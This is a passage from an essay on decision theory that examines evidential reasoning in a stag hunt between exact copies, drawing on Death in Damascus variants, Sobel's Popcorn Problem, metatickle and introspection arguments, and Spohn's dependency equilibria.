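Khan's other example is a version of Death in Damascus in which fleeing slightly reduces the agent's payoff. Staying in Damascus is worth 10 if Death is in Aleppo and 0 if he is in Damascus. Fleeing to Aleppo is worth −1 if Death is there and 9 if he is in Damascus. The acts are equally valuable when the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays and the probability given that she flees add up to 0.9. Both probabilities could be 0.45, so the disappearance of the correlation doesn't settle which act is better. Khan finds that the outcome can depend on where the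 agent starts, on the path the two probabilities take and on how quickly they converge relative to how quickly she decides.

We can apply Khan's test to the stag hunt. Stag and hare are equally valuable when r is 3/4, however likely the copy is to hunt stag if the agent hunts hare. Both conditional probabilities could be 3/4, so here too the details of the process matter. Khan considers it plausible that the two probabilities move towards each other by equal amounts until they meet. If they start at 1 and 0, they meet at 1/2, and V(stag) falls from 4 to 2. A hunter who at first leaned towards stag may then reverse course and become certain of hunting hare.

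But this can't be right for an exact copy, because she would end up certain that she will hunt hare while giving her copy even odds of hunting stag. If we keep p equal to x, the formula r = x + (1 − x)D applies again, with D now shrinking over time. At x = 0.5, stag is better only while D is above 0.5, and at x = 0.6, only while D is above 0.375. She ends up hunting stag if x reaches 3/4 before the correlation has faded too far, and hare otherwise. Huttegger's model doesn't fix how fast each process runs, so we can't use it to predict which animal she will hunt.

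### The Popcorn Problem

Sobel argues that the metatickle defence can fail even if the correlation disappears. A man in a cinema badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn", too briefly for anyone to notice, when and only when there is popcorn to buy. He considers himself very suggestible and thinks he will almost certainly go to the lobby if and only if the signal influences him. Going is very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there isn't. Staying is bad if there is popcorn and so-so if there isn't.

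His going would be strong evidence of popcorn, so EDT recommends going. Knowing that he follows EDT, he becomes confident that he will go and therefore confident that there is popcorn. By the time his act has stopped being evidence, he is nearly certain of popcorn and still thinks he should go. Yet he started with good reason to think there was none, and he has only deliberated since. Sobel concludes that the defence works only if the rational act is better in every state, as taking both boxes is.

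Neither act dominates in the stag hunt, so Sobel's point applies there. Suppose an evidential hunter starts with a p of 0.05. Her r is 1, so she values stag at 4 and becomes confident that she will hunt it, which raises her p towards 1. If self-knowledge then removes the correlation, V(stag) becomes 4p, which is now close to 4. She therefore still prefers stag, although CDT would have recommended hare at the start.

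Sobel presents this kind of reasoning as a mistake, and in the cinema it is one, because the man's deliberation neither puts popcorn in the lobby nor shows that someone else did. The hunter's confidence is better founded, because her copy has been deliberating in the same way and has become equally confident of stag. Her belief about what it will do is therefore true. Someone who rejects EDT because of the Popcorn Problem would still need another reason to reject its verdict in the stag hunt.

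### Whether introspection can screen off an exact copy

The models of Skyrms and Huttegger assume that the correlation can fade while the agent still regards both acts as possible. This can't happen with a deterministic exact copy. If she is certain that the copy will match her, the probability that it hunts stag given that she does is 1, whatever else she learns about herself. The equation in the metatickle defence then holds only if the probability that it hunts stag given T alone is also 1, which means she can already infer from T that both will hunt stag. If she can infer from T that both will hunt hare, the left side of the equation is undefined. She may learn from self-knowledge which act she and the copy will perform, but r remains 1 as long as she regards both acts as possible.

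Huttegger allows for cases where introspection fails to remove the correlation. He says an agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she accepts. If her act still provides evidence about the state after she knows all her relevant attitudes, he thinks she must believe that hidden factors are influencing her, so she does not regard herself as acting with integrity.

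This diagnosis fits a hunter with private randomness better than one with a deterministic copy. The latter may know her credences, utilities and rule but not yet have worked out what they recommend. Until she does, her act is evidence of what the copy will do, because the copy has to complete the same calculation. Nothing outside her reasons needs to influence either of them. Once she has finished the calculation, she knows both acts, and no correlation remains to be explained.

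Huttegger compares his position with Frank Ramsey's thesis that an agent's present choice is irrelevant, from her own point of view, to any past event. If she accepts the thesis, she can't treat her choice as evidence about how the copy was already disposed to act, and r falls back to p. But she must then set aside her certainty that her copy's disposition matches hers, so evidential theorists who want an r of 1 have good reason to reject the thesis.

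The value of r depends on what remains uncertain after the hunter has examined herself. If the same unknown fact will settle both acts, r is 1. If each hunter has her own slips or random events, r depends on how probable those are, so knowing that the procedures are identical is not enough to determine r.

### Dependency equilibria

Spohn proposed an equilibrium concept, dependency equilibrium, for players whose acts are correlated in this way. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus define it in *Dependency Equilibria* using a joint probability distribution over the players' acts. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act with positive probability gives its player the highest expected payoff conditional on her performing it. Aumann's correlated equilibrium also allows the acts to be correlated, but it evaluates an alternative act using the player's beliefs conditional on her original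 act, as the ratifiability test does. A dependency equilibrium uses her beliefs conditional on the alternative, as EDT does. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, which was the concept's original purpose.

Spohn and colleagues think that such correlations can have an ordinary causal explanation. Two criminals who have long worked together may have shaped each other's beliefs and desires, and the resulting dependence can remain when the police put them in separate cells. Neither prisoner has to believe that his choice will influence his partner's.

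In the worked game, if the copies are certain to match, both hunt stag with some probability x and otherwise both hunt hare. For any x strictly between 0 and 1, the conditional payoff is 4 for stag and 3 for hare. The distribution is then not a dependency equilibrium, because hare has positive probability despite its lower payoff. If x is 1, the distribution is an equilibrium, because hare has probability 0 and would yield only 3.

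If the copies can differ, there are also equilibria in which both acts have positive probability. Each hunter's r must then be exactly 3/4, so if both hunt stag with probability t, each hunts stag alone with probability t/3, and both hunt hare the rest of the time. Any t above 0 and up to 3/5 is possible, and each hunter's expected payoff is always 3. The ratifiable mixture from the causal analysis is the case t = 9/16, where the acts are independent.

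The certainty that both will hunt hare is harder to test, because stag then has probability 0 and its conditional payoff is undefined. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes this reliance on non-zero probabilities as a technical flaw in Spohn's definition. Spohn's remedy is to consider a sequence of distributions that give every act positive probability and converge to the one in question. In the worked game, both hunting hare is an equilibrium if the conditional payoff of stag converges to at most 3 along some such sequence.

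Whether a sequence passes depends on how the copies' acts are related along the way:

| Sequence approaching "both hunt hare" | r along the sequence | Limit of V(stag) | Supports both hunting hare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hunts stag independently with probability 1/n | 1/n | 0 | Yes |
| The mixed equilibria above, with t shrinking to 0 | 3/4 | 3 | Yes |
| The copies always match, and both hunt stag with probability 1/n | 1 | 4 | No |

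Both players hunting hare is a dependency equilibrium, because the definition requires only one suitable sequence. This agrees with a theorem in *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) that every Nash equilibrium of a two-by-two game is a dependency equilibrium under Spohn's definition. The same paper notes that this does not always hold under a slightly stricter definition for such boundary cases. *Dependency equilibria* (2024), a separate mathematical study, proposes two alternative definitions.

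But the definition by limits is too permissive for an exact copy, since it lets us choose a sequence in which the copies fail to match. Spohn and colleagues also give a finer definition that makes the conditional probabilities part of the equilibrium, even for acts with probability 0. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning in groups of agents, restates the concept in a similar way. Under this definition, to describe an equilibrium in which both hunt hare, we must also specify what the copy does if the agent hunts stag. If r is at most 3/4, both hunting hare is an equilibrium. If r is 1, the only equilibrium is both hunting stag.

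Without perfect matching, dependency equilibrium does not select stag. Spohn and colleagues prove that no player can expect less in a dependency equilibrium than she could guarantee herself, which is 3 in the worked game. An outcome in which one hunter is certain to pursue the stag alone is therefore ruled out. (In Hi-Lo, where a player can guarantee only 0, even certain miscoordination is a dependency equilibrium.) They also prove that any outcome at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. Both hunting stag therefore qualifies, but so does both hunting hare. To choose between them, the players need a further principle, such as preferring an equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for everyone. Spohn and colleagues leave this problem open and say that it looks even more pressing for dependency equilibrium than for Nash equilibrium.

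They also consider players who reach an equilibrium by deliberating. Some of their models adjust each player's probabilities separately, which they warn can gradually destroy the player's belief that the acts are correlated. Another model raises the probability only of combinations in which every player's act is best, given the correlation. If the copies start out certain that their acts will match, and give each animal some probability, the only such combination is both hunting stag, and deliberation moves towards it.

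An evidential hunter who is already certain that both copies will hunt hare gets no such help. To give stag a value, she has to consider what she would believe if she hunted it. She could give up her belief that the procedure selects hare and conclude that the copy is hunting stag too, in which case EDT recommends stag. Or she could keep that belief, conclude that she has slipped and expect the copy to be hunting hare, in which case EDT recommends hare. If the game rules out slips as firmly as it rules out differences between the copies, she should give up her belief about the procedure. If she is only very sure that slips don't happen, she may be even surer that the procedure selects hare, and then hunting stag would suggest that she had slipped.
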